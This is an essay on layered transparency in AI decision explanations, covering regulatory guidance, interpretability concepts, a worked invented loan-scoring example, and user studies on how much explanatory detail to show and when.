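# Layered Transparency in AI: Explanation, Usability and the Risk of Reverse Engineering

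## What layered transparency is and what it has to balance

Layered transparency means disclosing information about an AI system in layers, ordered by level of detail. A bank that uses a model to judge loan applications might tell every applicant the decision and the main reason for it, give a fuller breakdown to those who ask, and let only the regulator inspect the model. Layers differ in whether people see them at first or on request, and in who may see them. A layer's recipient is the person or body it is meant for, which may be a user, a person affected by a decision, an operator, an auditor or a regulator.

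Layered transparency can refer to layers of detail or layers of access, which are easy to confuse. Layers of detail let a reader start with a summary and read on as far as she likes. Layers of access give different recipients different information, so an auditor can see material that an applicant cannot.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, recommends that organisations using AI to help make decisions about people explain those decisions in layers. Under *Task 6*, a chapter of the ICO's guidance on explaining such decisions, an organisation works out which explanations matter most to the person concerned and gives those first. It puts the others in a second and possibly a third layer, behind tabs, links or expanding sections. This is meant to spare people fatigue while keeping everything within easy reach. Interface designers use the term progressive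 disclosure for the general technique of showing a short explanation first and more only when the user asks. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) proposes an explanation of this kind, with a plain-language summary on top, then the passages that influenced the system's classification of a review, and a ranked list of features for anyone who wants more detail.

Layers of access start from the question in the title of *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett et al., 2018), which replaces the question of whether a system is interpretable. The paper distinguishes six roles: people who create a system, people who operate it, people who act on its outputs, people affected by the resulting decisions, people whose personal data was used to train it, and examiners such as auditors or ombudsmen. Other schemes sort recipients by what they can understand. *A Transparency Index Framework for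 AI in Education* (2022) has three tiers based on technical background, and warns that companies need significant resources and time to make a system transparent to educators and others without that background. Whether someone can understand information is a separate question from whether they should have access to it. If layers only organise detail, anyone with enough patience can read them all, so every layer has to be fit for publication. Restricting access lets an organisation include a layer that it would never publish.

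The ICO interprets articles 13 and 14 of the General Data Protection Regulation as requiring organisations to volunteer meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions with serious effects, and article 15 as letting people obtain it on request at any time. Parliament changed the British rules on such decisions in 2025, and the ICO has published its draft guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) on the new rules for consultation. Beyond the law there is little agreement. AI Singapore's *Transparency and explainability for AI* (2026), which reports on a roundtable of regulators, practitioners and academics, describes the field as being in the early stages of working out what information should go to whom, when and why.

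### How a system works, and why it gave an answer

"Transparency" has both a broad and a narrow use. The first concern of the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* is that people should know when AI is in use. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) lists seven definitions from different perspectives and calls the term a suitcase word, meaning that people use it for whatever they need it to mean.

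The narrow use comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which separated two things that researchers had been calling interpretability. One of them, transparency, concerns how a model works and has three levels. Simulatability means that a person can take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency means that the training procedure has known properties, such as a proof that it settles on a single solution. A simple type of model does not guarantee any of these. For example, a linear model with thousands of heavily engineered inputs is harder for a person to work through than a compact neural network.

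An explanation here means an account of why the system gave a particular output. Lipton's post-hoc explanations are of this kind, and they need not expose the mechanism. For example, an explanation might be that the model classified a tumour as malignant because the model treats it as similar to certain other tumours. People also explain their choices without anyone inspecting their brains, and their explanations can mislead too. Lipton noted that admissions offices' talk of "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Lipton also described a system in which one model chooses actions and a second learns to produce the explanations that human players had given. The second model's explanations can be plausible without describing what the first model does. A first layer made up only of explanations therefore needs something beneath it that people can use to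 check them.

Layered transparency includes both, usually with explanations near the top and transparency in Lipton's sense further down. *A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms* (2021) distinguishes the two slightly differently. It defines transparency as providing insight into a model, and explainability as translating that insight into something a person can understand. Under these definitions, one technical result can be explained in different ways for different readers. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) also separates evidence from its communication, and cites studies in which an explanation that did not suit its reader led to misplaced reliance even though the underlying evidence was correct.

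### What a layer can hold

The shallowest layer is the decision itself, which can come with a confidence figure, usually a probability that the answer is right. The next layer gives the main reasons, describing two or three inputs in ordinary words, such as "you are using most of your available credit".

A feature attribution replaces those words with a number for each input, showing how much that input contributed to this one output. SHAP and LIME are two widely used methods. SHAP divides the difference between this output and an average one among the inputs. LIME fits a small linear model to the original model's behaviour near this case and uses the linear model's coefficients as the explanation. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, caution that importance scores may not be a complete explanation and are better as a first step.

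A counterfactual explanation describes a similar input that would have received a different decision, such as the same application with a smaller debt. An input gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. This differs from an attribution, because an input may have contributed a great deal to a result even though changing it slightly would hardly affect the output. For images, software can turn the gradient into a saliency map, which highlights the regions where a change would most affect the output. Lipton warns that these maps hold only locally, so changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

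Attributions, counterfactuals and gradients each concern a single case. A global surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the original across all inputs, such as a short decision tree used in place of a neural network. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two models agree. Belle and Papantonis report that practitioners mostly compare the models' accuracy instead, which is a looser test because two models can be equally accurate but make mistakes on different cases.

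Documentation covers training data, tests, known limits and the people responsible. Developers publish much of it in standard write-ups called model cards, which describe a single model, and system cards, which describe a whole product. The bottom layer consists of the code and the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. These contain everything about how the model computes its outputs, but in a large network a person can understand almost none of it by looking at them.

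### The explanation object

In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) divided the people who ask "why?" of an AI system into developers, theorists, ethicists and users. They made an early proposal to serve all four groups from one composite "explanation object" rather than write a separate explanation for each. The object contains all the information the groups need, and software can unpack the part that suits a given recipient. It has three layers, which they illustrated with a wildlife monitoring system that labels a picture "gorilla".

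| Layer | What it holds | Main recipients | In the wildlife system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Traceability | Links to the model's internal states, to show that it "did the thing right" | Developers and theorists | A saliency map of the picture |
| 2. Justification | An after-the-fact account of how input and output features relate in meaning, to show that it "did the right thing" | Developers and users | Labels that identify the salient regions as gorilla features |
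| 3. Assurance | An after-the-fact account with explicit reference to policy, to show that it "does the right thing" in general | Users and ethicists | Pictures of humans that the system does not mistake for gorillas |

The links between the layers are central to the idea. Layer 3 connects to layer 2, and layer 2 to layer 1, so someone can trace an assurance to the public back to what happened inside the model. Without layer 1, the whole account could be a rationalisation. The layers are numbered from the machine outwards, so a user of the wildlife system would start at layer 2 or 3, whereas the ICO's "first layer" is whatever the reader sees first.

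A year later, *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece, Cerutti and colleagues, 2019) applied the layered explanation object to military coalitions. In its example, software monitoring a public marketplace detects sudden violent movement on video. Audio from the same place picks up rhythmic chanting, and together the two suggest a harmless local dance. Traceability here means showing which stretches of video and sound counted most. Justification means explaining how the system inferred the meaning of the scene from them. Assurance means giving some evidence that the system compared the aggressive interpretation with the harmless one.

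Neither paper reports a trial with users, so the object remains a design. Its layers are based on what each recipient needs, and neither paper addresses whom to keep out. The central idea recurs in later work. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes a shared record, kept over the whole life of a system, from which people can derive many explanations. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), an interview study of people who build systems out of several cooperating language models, also concludes that transparency has to be a layered practice. One participant observed that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something has gone wrong, which is a reason to maintain the deep layers even if nobody opens them for months.

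### The two limits

People have limited attention. Preece and colleagues warned that a detailed account of how a model works may overwhelm the recipient, and that more information does not necessarily improve performance. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders and 56 policymakers. Only 28% of end-users said that current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. More documents may not help, because only 29% of end-users knew of system cards or had used them, compared with 73% of builders, and the end-users who did know them found them less useful. One of the things end-users missed most was an indication of how confident the system is in its answer, which can be short.

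The survey drew its respondents from an online panel and the researchers' own networks. It recorded which features they believed were available in a tool they used, so a low figure may mean that respondents never found a feature that exists. For a layered design, that is hardly better than leaving the feature out.

The other limit is that people besides the intended recipient can use information about a system. An adversary can look for inputs that defeat the system. A competitor can use the disclosures for model extraction, which means building a working copy of the model from its answers to queries. An applicant can use them for gaming, which means changing what the model measures without changing what the measure stands for. In Lipton's example of credit scores, a borrower can improve her debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, but she is no more likely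 to repay.

Smith and colleagues mention intellectual property and exposure to copyright claims among companies' other reasons for withholding information. They also cite a Stanford index that scores developers of large models on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025.

The ICO treats the danger as real but greater in some settings than in others. In *Benefits and risks*, a chapter of the same guidance that is now under review, it accepts that an organisation looking for fraud has a stronger case for saying less about its reasoning. In many other settings, it says, detail helps people adjust their behaviour legitimately and get the outcome that both sides want. It advises organisations to start by assuming they will be fully open about the reasons for a decision, disclose less where they must, and document why. The ICO also doubts that the explanations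 it recommends would normally reveal source code or trade secrets. That is probably right, but a competitor who can copy a model's behaviour does not need its source code.

Usability and security sometimes favour the same choice. A list of two or three main reasons is easy to read and reveals little about the model, because many different models would produce the same list. Publishing the weights and code overwhelms ordinary readers and lets others copy the model. A precise counterfactual, however, helps both the applicant and a copyist. An applicant who learns exactly how far her use of credit would have to fall has a target she can act on, but a copyist can use the same information to locate part of the model's decision boundary, then trace the rest with enough made-up applications. A probability with six decimal places is even shorter, and it also gives a copyist more information than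 a yes or no. Pages about who tested a model and who is accountable for it are long but nearly worthless to him. The length of a disclosure is therefore a poor guide to its risk, and an organisation that has decided what to show first must still decide who can see more.

### An invented loan model

A small loan model, invented for the purpose, puts numbers to this. It has four inputs: income, credit utilisation (the share of her available credit that the applicant is using), late payments and length of credit history. The lender standardises each one by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that 0 is average and 1.0 is one standard deviation above it. The model then computes

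score = 0.8 × income − 1.2 × credit utilisation − 0.6 × late payments + 0.3 × length of history − 0.2

and the lender approves the loan at a score of 0 or more. The form is simple but not far-fetched. According to the ICO's *Task 3*, the standards of justification for credit and loan decisions largely dictate fully transparent, easily understandable systems, and Lipton notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO chose logistic regression, a close relative of this formula, partly because people can interpret it. Anyone with the five coefficients can work out a decision by hand.

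The applicant earns more than average (income 0.5), but she uses more of her credit (credit utilisation 1.0), has paid late more often (late payments 1.0) and has a shorter record (length of history −0.5). Her score is 0.4 − 1.2 − 0.6 − 0.15 − 0.2 = −1.75, and the lender refuses the loan.

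## Choosing what a person sees first

The lender in the invented example must tell the applicant why it refused her. To choose a first layer, it lists the facts it could include, scores them for this applicant, uses the scores to shorten the list, and puts back any warnings it removed.

### Scoring the candidates

In the loan example, the items the lender could show the applicant include the decision, how much each input contributed to her score, the values recorded for those inputs, how reliable the model is for applicants like her, and how to ask for a review. The decision goes first without needing to be ranked, and the scoring rule determines the order of the rest.

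The simplest rule ranks inputs by the size of their contribution, which in this model is the coefficient multiplied by the standardised value. For the applicant, credit utilisation comes first and late payments second. The lender can apply this rule without knowing anything about the reader, so an applicant and an auditor would get the same list.

Another rule favours reasons the recipient can change. The applicant can reduce her credit utilisation by paying down a balance, but only time will lengthen her history. A list based on this rule alone would omit the main reason for a refusal if she could not change it, and would wrongly imply that a small repayment would be enough. For a loan applicant, it is better to rank reasons by their contribution to the decision and mark the ones she can act on.

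A fact can also be worth showing first because the person doesn't expect it. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, draw on persuasion research to argue that people rely on quick cues while a system behaves as expected, and think carefully about it only when it surprises them. A clinician who already suspects a tumour, for example, learns little from a list of the features that made her suspect it, and more from a finding that suggests otherwise. To select such findings, the system needs a record of what she expects, and the easiest way to get one is to ask for her own diagnosis first.

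An explanation can focus on why the system chose one answer rather than another, but people do not always prefer this to a full explanation. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) compared the two types for software agents that plan from beliefs, desires and intentions. Across six scenarios, participants preferred the contrastive version in two and the full version in two, and had no clear preference in the other two.

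An operator running machinery should first see the facts with the highest expected cost of not knowing them. That cost is the chance that a fact would change what she does, multiplied by the loss if she acts without it. Suppose a vibration reading would change her decision one time in ten and save £200 when it did. Its expected cost is £20. A sensor fault that matters one time in a thousand, but would then wreck a £1 million machine, has an expected cost of £1,000. The fault should therefore appear first, even if it contributed nothing to the system's output. This rule is hard to apply because someone has to estimate the chances and losses in advance, and rare faults are the hardest to estimate.

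### Cutting the list

Once the reasons are in order, a simple rule for shortening the list is to show the fewest reasons whose contributions reach a set share of the total, such as 80%. The contributions against the applicant total 1.95.

| Reason for refusal | Contribution | Running total | Share of 1.95 reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 1.20 | 1.20 | 62% |
| Late payments | 0.60 | 1.80 | 92% |
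| Short credit history | 0.15 | 1.95 | 100% |

Two reasons are enough, so the lender would tell the applicant that it refused the loan mainly because she uses a large share of her available credit and has often paid late.

The 80% figure is a judgement, but the lender can check the result against the decision. If the applicant's credit utilisation were average and nothing else changed, her score would be −0.55 and the lender would still refuse her. If her late payments were average too, her score would be 0.05 and the lender would approve the loan. A list with only the first reason would have led her to hope, wrongly, that improving her credit utilisation would be enough.

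The result also depends on which contributions the total includes. The 1.95 excludes income, which added 0.40 in her favour. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) instead calculates each feature's share from the absolute size of all contributions. This raises the total to 2.35, so the first two reasons make up only 77% of it and the 80% rule adds her income to the list. That might suit a loan officer weighing both sides, but an applicant would wonder why a good income appears among the reasons for refusing her.

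With ten equal contributions, the rule would list eight reasons in an arbitrary order. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that even a short list of the top features needs distinct scores. It measures how distinct they are with entropy, which is low when one feature holds nearly all the attribution and rises as the scores even out. When entropy is high, the lender would do better to say that many small factors decided the case.

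### How long the list should be

Legal limits aside, experiments have not established one right number of reasons to give. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), participants compared explanations of a scheduling decision that cited two people's preferences with longer ones that cited three or four. They tended to find the shorter version easier to understand, and much more so when the longer one cited four. The study measured which explanation people favoured, not how well they understood it. Ramaswamy and colleagues, cited in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), studied explanations built from concepts in an image. The largest group of participants wanted fewer than 16 concepts, but people were most accurate with at most 8.

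In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) gave 32 participants explanations of the data used to train a system. Participants preferred the detailed versions and rated them higher for trust, fairness and understanding, even though these versions took more mental effort.

These ratings are a poor guide to whether detail helps people judge an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers from language models and asked how likely each was to be right. Answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words), or only a statement of the model's confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect,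 people scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the confidence statement.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations led people to accept a model's right answers more often, but also its wrong ones, which is over-reliance. People who saw an explanation were also less likely to ask a follow-up question, so in a layered design, a convincing first layer may stop people from opening the next one.

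Many people will not read even the first layer properly. The vast majority of participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) did not read every explanation in detail, so the most important fact belongs in the opening line. The effect of length also depends on the medium. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), which had 75 online workers in each condition, longer explanations made people better at noticing wrong answers when shown on a screen but worse when spoken. Condensing the long explanations into denser summaries did not help listeners, so a word limit alone would not have solved the problem.

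### Leaving things out or simplifying them

A designer can shorten an explanation by leaving out parts of the system's reasoning or by describing a simpler system than the real one. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes the two by calling an explanation complete if it covers all of the system and sound if what it says about the system is true.

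The researchers gave 17 people without a computing background up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper. The recommender chose artists by finding listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs by combining 100 decision trees. To reduce soundness, they described a single tree, or even a tree with only one feature, in place of the 100. To reduce completeness, they left out material such as the overview of how the recommender worked. One group received explanations high in both soundness and completeness, one received explanations with medium levels of both, and two received explanations high in one and low in the other.

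Most people who received the medium explanations were among those who understood the recommender least, although the researchers had expected these explanations to work best. Three of the four best scores came from the group with the fullest and most accurate explanations. People with accurate but incomplete explanations also understood the system poorly. Those with complete but oversimplified ones understood it better, but trusted the explanations least. One person in this group could not see why the recommender kept using loudness and never used energy.

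This seems to count against short lists, but the study had only four or five people in a group, so it can only suggest patterns. The task also differed from reading a loan refusal. Participants had sessions of up to two hours to work out how a recommender behaved, which is closer to using and correcting a system every day than to understanding a single loan decision. The finding about trust applies more readily to loan refusals, since a reader may notice when a simplified reason is wrong. The lender can leave out the short credit history and say that a smaller factor also counted against her, but it should not describe a simpler formula than the one it used.

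### Warnings that stay in

The first layer should say when the system has low confidence, the input is unlike anything it learned from, some data is missing, or the system is known to fail on that kind of case, whatever score these facts receive. Ranking by contribution can leave them out because none of them is a contribution to the result.

The problem is clearest when data is missing. Suppose the lender has no record of an applicant's late payments and fills the gap with the average. The standardised value is then 0, so late payments contribute nothing and can never appear on the list, however much the true figure would have mattered.

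An unfamiliar input can look like a strong reason for a model's prediction. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports this effect in four randomised experiments with 3,800 people. In the main design, participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its prediction. The researchers matched the models so that they gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment and only the presentation differed.

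People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were best at guessing what it would predict. They followed its advice no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its workings hidden, although following it would have made them more accurate. The participants then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced the apartment. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

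The second experiment repeated this result with prices closer to the American median. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The fourth used only the two-feature model and told some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who weren't told this were again worse at correcting the mistake when they could see the coefficients. Those who were told corrected more, and seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference.

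Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm to information overload, which fits the effect of the message but may not fully explain the harm. Their participants were members of the public using one kind of model for one task. Still, the mistake was harder to correct even when people saw only two coefficients, so shortening the list would not have been enough. Ranking by contribution would not have helped either. In the 726-square-foot version of the apartment, the bathrooms added $1,050,000 and the floor area, at $1,000 a square foot, added $726,000. The ranking would have listed the three bathrooms as the top reason for the high price, even though they made the prediction unreliable.

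Explanations in words may hide unfamiliar inputs in a similar way. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used language models to turn SHAP attributions for household energy forecasts into readable prose. The prose made language models standing in for human readers worse at flagging forecasts based on unfamiliar inputs. This result is a reason to test the effect on people, but it isn't evidence that the effect occurs in them.

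The evidence for showing low confidence is more direct. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure". When the researchers analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did not choose more correct answers, since most lacked the knowledge to replace a wrong one, so a low-confidence warning is most useful when people also have someone to ask.

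Warnings about known failures have to come from earlier tests, because nothing in the calculation for a single case reveals them. If a lender's tests show that its model does badly on people who have recently moved from abroad, the lender has to add a warning to their applications. It also has to decide how unusual or uncertain a case must be before a warning appears, because nobody would know which applications to check if every one had a warning.

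### Where a ranked list goes wrong

When several inputs measure nearly the same thing, their contribution is split among them. Suppose the lender replaces credit utilisation with three inputs that usually move together: utilisation across all cards, utilisation on the main card, and the number of cards near their limit. Each has a coefficient of −0.4 and, for this applicant, a value of 1.0. The decision is the same, but each input now contributes 0.40, so late payments, at 0.60, become the top reason. The 80% rule then requires four reasons, three of which give her almost the same information. The lender can avoid this by adding related contributions together before ranking them, though someone has to decide which inputs are related.

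Some explanation methods assume that inputs are independent, an assumption Belle and Papantonis call "serious and limiting". Correlated inputs can also produce reasons that look like mistakes. In the apartment experiments, the eight-feature model gave the total number of rooms a negative coefficient because that number overlaps with the number of bedrooms. A buyer who read that extra rooms lowered the price might reasonably conclude that the model was broken.

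Attribution methods can also rank the same inputs differently, even on a model as simple as this one. SHAP, treating the inputs as independent, would give the contributions already listed, with late payments second and income third. Basic LIME would return the model's coefficients, which rank income (0.8) above late payments (0.6). Both rankings are valid because the two methods measure different things.

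The ranking also depends on whom the applicant is compared with. The contributions above compare her with an average applicant, whose score of −0.2 would also lead to a refusal. Suppose the lender instead compares her with an applicant it approved, who has an income of 1.0, credit utilisation and late payments of −0.5, and an average history. Her income of 0.5 is lower than his, so it now counts against her by 0.40 and ranks above her short history. This may be the better comparison for someone asking why she was turned down. The lender should choose the method and the comparison before it sees the cases, because otherwise it could pick whichever gives the most convenient reasons. Credit utilisation comes first in all three rankings, so it is the reason the lender can give with most confidence.

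People also draw conclusions from what an explanation leaves out. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) warn that users draw incorrect conclusions this way, and propose pairing explanations so that one fills the gaps in another. Every participant in the music study had a full list of the recommender's inputs, yet each assumed at some point that it used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice.

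A short list can also hide an error the reader needs to see. A second applicant, for example, has credit utilisation of 0.5, late payments of 0.5 and an average history. His income is 1.5, but the lender has recorded it as 0. His score is −1.1 and the lender refuses him, giving credit utilisation and late payments as the reasons. These two factors make up all the contributions against him, so a stricter cutting rule would add nothing to the list. With the correct income, his score would be 0.1 and the lender would approve the loan. He could spot the mistake at once if he saw the income the lender had used, which is a good reason to put the recorded values in the first layer or one click below it.

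## Opening deeper layers on demand

Progressive disclosure shows the decision and the main reasons by default and lets the reader open further layers on demand. The next layer, one click away, might list the recorded inputs and what each one contributed. A loan applicant whose income the lender recorded wrongly can find the mistake there, but only if he opens that layer. He can open another layer if he still has a question, or return to his task when he has read enough, which might mean correcting a record, asking for a review or accepting the refusal.

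The technique is older than explainable AI. Springer and Whittaker trace it to early word processors and the Xerox Star, an early office computer, where designers hid advanced controls from beginners. Jakob Nielsen, in *Progressive Disclosure: From Training Wheels to Week-Long AI Agents*, describes an experiment in which beginners learned to type letters on a system with the riskier functions blocked. They learned faster and scored better on a comprehension test than people with the full system, who spent almost a quarter of their time recovering from errors that the blocked version made impossible. This benefit doesn't fully extend to explanations, because hiding part of an explanation leaves the system's mistakes in place and stops the reader from seeing them.

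The simplest way to open a deeper layer is for the user to request it with a button, a link or a typed question. This keeps the screen clear, but it relies on users knowing that there is something they need to see. An output that differs from what the user expected can also act as a trigger, but the software can detect the mismatch only if it has a record of the expectation. Otherwise, the surprise can only make the user more likely to request the layer. Finally, the system can open a layer automatically, for example whenever the model's confidence falls below a set level. This reaches people who would never have asked, but it also interrupts people who don't need the layer, and a rule based on confidence misses cases in which the model is confident and wrong.

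### The E-meter studies

Springer and Whittaker based their proposals on two studies of the E-meter, a web page that estimates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. Its model gives a weight to each of 600 words and combines the weights of those that appear in the text. The researchers trained it on 6,249 diary entries by 164 people who had rated their own moods. Its estimates are off by about 16 points on average on a scale of 0 to 100, so users had a fair chance of seeing it make a mistake. The document-level version showed only a gauge, which filled towards green for positive writing and emptied towards red for negative writing. The word-level version also coloured each word, as the user typed, by its weight.

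Study 1 began with 100 people recruited online, of whom 26 were dropped because of their answers to open questions, leaving 74. Participants first watched animations of both versions processing filler text in Latin and predicted how accurate each would be. They expected the word-level version to be more accurate, rating it 4.57 against 4.24 for the gauge alone, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.022). Each participant then used both versions, writing at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience each time. Afterwards, participants split evenly over which version they would rather use again, with 37 choosing each, and they trusted the two about equally.

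Thirteen participants gave distraction as a reason for preferring the gauge. One of them would not have minded the colours if there had been a way to switch them on and off. Yet a standard workload questionnaire that people filled in after writing showed no difference between the versions (p = 0.95). Springer and Whittaker suggest that a more sensitive measure, taken during writing, might have shown a difference. Another possible explanation is that the colours annoyed people without making the task harder.

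Nearly a quarter of those who chose the gauge said they liked it because it considered their writing as a whole. But both versions ran the same model, which processes words one at a time and ignores their context. The gauge also hid the model's mistakes. One participant chose the gauge because the word-level version marked "isolated", which expressed the most negative thought in the text, as unimportant. The gauge made the same mistake but didn't show it. People's liking for a simple view is therefore poor evidence that it serves them well, because some like it for abilities the system doesn't have.

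In Study 2, twelve students thought aloud while they used the E-meter. The researchers analysed ten of the interviews because the other two had no audio recording. Half of the students saw the coloured words as they typed. The others saw them only after they had finished, by pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Several students found the colouring excessive and wanted to see only the strongly emotional words. Some also mistook correct details for errors. The model gave "I" a slightly negative weight, which fits research linking frequent use of the first person singular to depression, but students thought the word should be neutral. Four saw a contradiction between the gauge and the colours. Two of them had assumed the gauge showed the balance of positive and negative words, but a single strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones. One of the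 two worked this out after noticing how far "upset" had moved the gauge.

Another student pressed the button, saw every word coloured, and wanted to press it again to get bullet points on why the system worked as it did. This led Springer and Whittaker to propose a longer sequence. The first press would show one sentence on how the rating works, and the next would show the few words that counted most. Further presses would add the remaining words, then an explanation of how the researchers collected the data or a summary of the model. For a system that predicts a patient's risk of disease, they suggest ending with a tool that lets a clinician change the patient's details and see how the prediction changes. Their studies support starting with a few important words and letting people control the display, but they did not test either sequence.

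### When people want to look

Springer (2019), in *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable*, a doctoral thesis, reports two follow-up studies that help to explain the even split in preferences. In one, 41 people recruited online each used a single version of the E-meter and rated its accuracy. Springer measured violated expectation as the gap between a participant's own rating of how positive the text was and the rating that she thought the meter had given. With the gauge alone, a larger gap went with a much lower accuracy rating (a correlation of −0.90). With coloured words, the correlation was only −0.18 and not statistically significant. The coefficients of Springer's regression give these two lines:

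gauge alone: accuracy rating = 6.99 − 1.74 × gap

coloured words: accuracy rating = 5.59 − 0.68 × gap

When the meter agreed exactly with the participant, colouring the words lowered the expected accuracy rating by 1.4 points. When the meter was two points out, the colours raised it by 0.7. The effect changed direction at a gap of about 1.3 points. The detail reassured people whom the meter had surprised and unsettled people who had been content with it. These ratings are opinions about accuracy, so a fall isn't necessarily a harm. Someone who becomes doubtful after seeing real errors may understand the system better.

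In the other study, 53 people wrote two texts each. The page interrupted them three times per text and coloured the words until they pressed a button to carry on writing. Each time, before the colours appeared, they rated how far the meter was from their own judgement. For each extra point of difference, people looked at the colours 7% longer, or 23% longer at the maximum of three points. They looked longest the first time, which was also when most of them said their understanding had improved. All but one ended up with a correct idea of how the meter worked. Because the colours appeared automatically, the timings show how interested people were once a layer was open, but not whether they would have opened it themselves.

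Springer interviewed 17 university advisers as they tried a system for predicting which students would drop out. It rated each student's risk as low, moderate or high, and a "View Detail" link beside the rating opened a list of the factors behind it. Advisers were eager to look at the explanation when a rating surprised them, but the interviewer often had to prompt them when it matched their expectation. One adviser had expected a student to be at high risk, but accepted the low rating after noticing in the explanation that the student was an international transfer student.

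Another adviser agreed with a moderate rating, then found that the explanation listed a first-term grade average of 3.3. The adviser thought that the true figure might be 1.8 and that the system had either miscalculated it or counted courses from elsewhere. Someone who opens the explanation only when a rating is surprising would have missed this. Such a person is unlikely to catch errors that produce the rating they expected, and is likely to act on it.

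Springer recommends showing explanations early in a person's use of a system and when it violates her expectations. Before relying on the ratings, the advisers looked up students with different records, often choosing ones they knew well so that they could judge the predictions. An organisation could encourage similar checks by opening the deeper layer automatically for a new user's first few cases, including some where she already knows the answer, and leaving it closed after that.

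### Asking before seeing the answer

Having to request the system's suggestion can also make people think before they see it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this as one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people engage with a decision instead of accepting the machine's answer. They recruited 260 people online and analysed data from 199. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times in four.

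The on-demand design showed participants the AI's suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button. A second design made them answer first and then let them revise, and a third made them wait 30 seconds. For comparison, two designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these added a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. Some participants also worked without any AI. The table combines the results for each type of design and gives agreement ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

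| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the best ingredient and replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| "I trust this AI's suggestions" | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
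| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient but did not improve overall performance. People without any AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Of the three ratings, only complexity differed significantly between the two types of AI design. People who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a designer who relied on satisfaction scores could easily pick the version whose users catch the fewest errors.

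The benefit also depended on how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants into two groups by this trait. On questions that the AI got wrong, cognitive forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient, but only the group that enjoys such thinking more chose both the right ingredient and the right replacement significantly more often. That group also trusted and liked these designs less.

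These results don't show that an on-demand button works by itself. The three cognitive forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, and the main comparisons pool them. The button also hid both the AI's suggestion and the explanation, while a loan applicant sees the decision first. The experiment is more relevant to a loan officer, who could assess an application before asking for the model's recommendation. It gives little reason to hide an explanation once the recommendation is visible.

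### Revealing detail in steps

*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), a project page on what appears to be the same 32-person experiment as Anik and Bunt's, offers a more direct comparison. Participants received a short or detailed explanation of the data behind a property recommendation tool, either all at once or in steps. They then rated their workload and wrote a critique of the tool. The detailed explanation in steps led to the best critiques, and participants rated its workload about the same as that of the short versions. Showing all the detail at once did not consistently produce better critiques than the short explanation. Splitting the short explanation into steps made little difference, presumably because it contained too little to be worth dividing.

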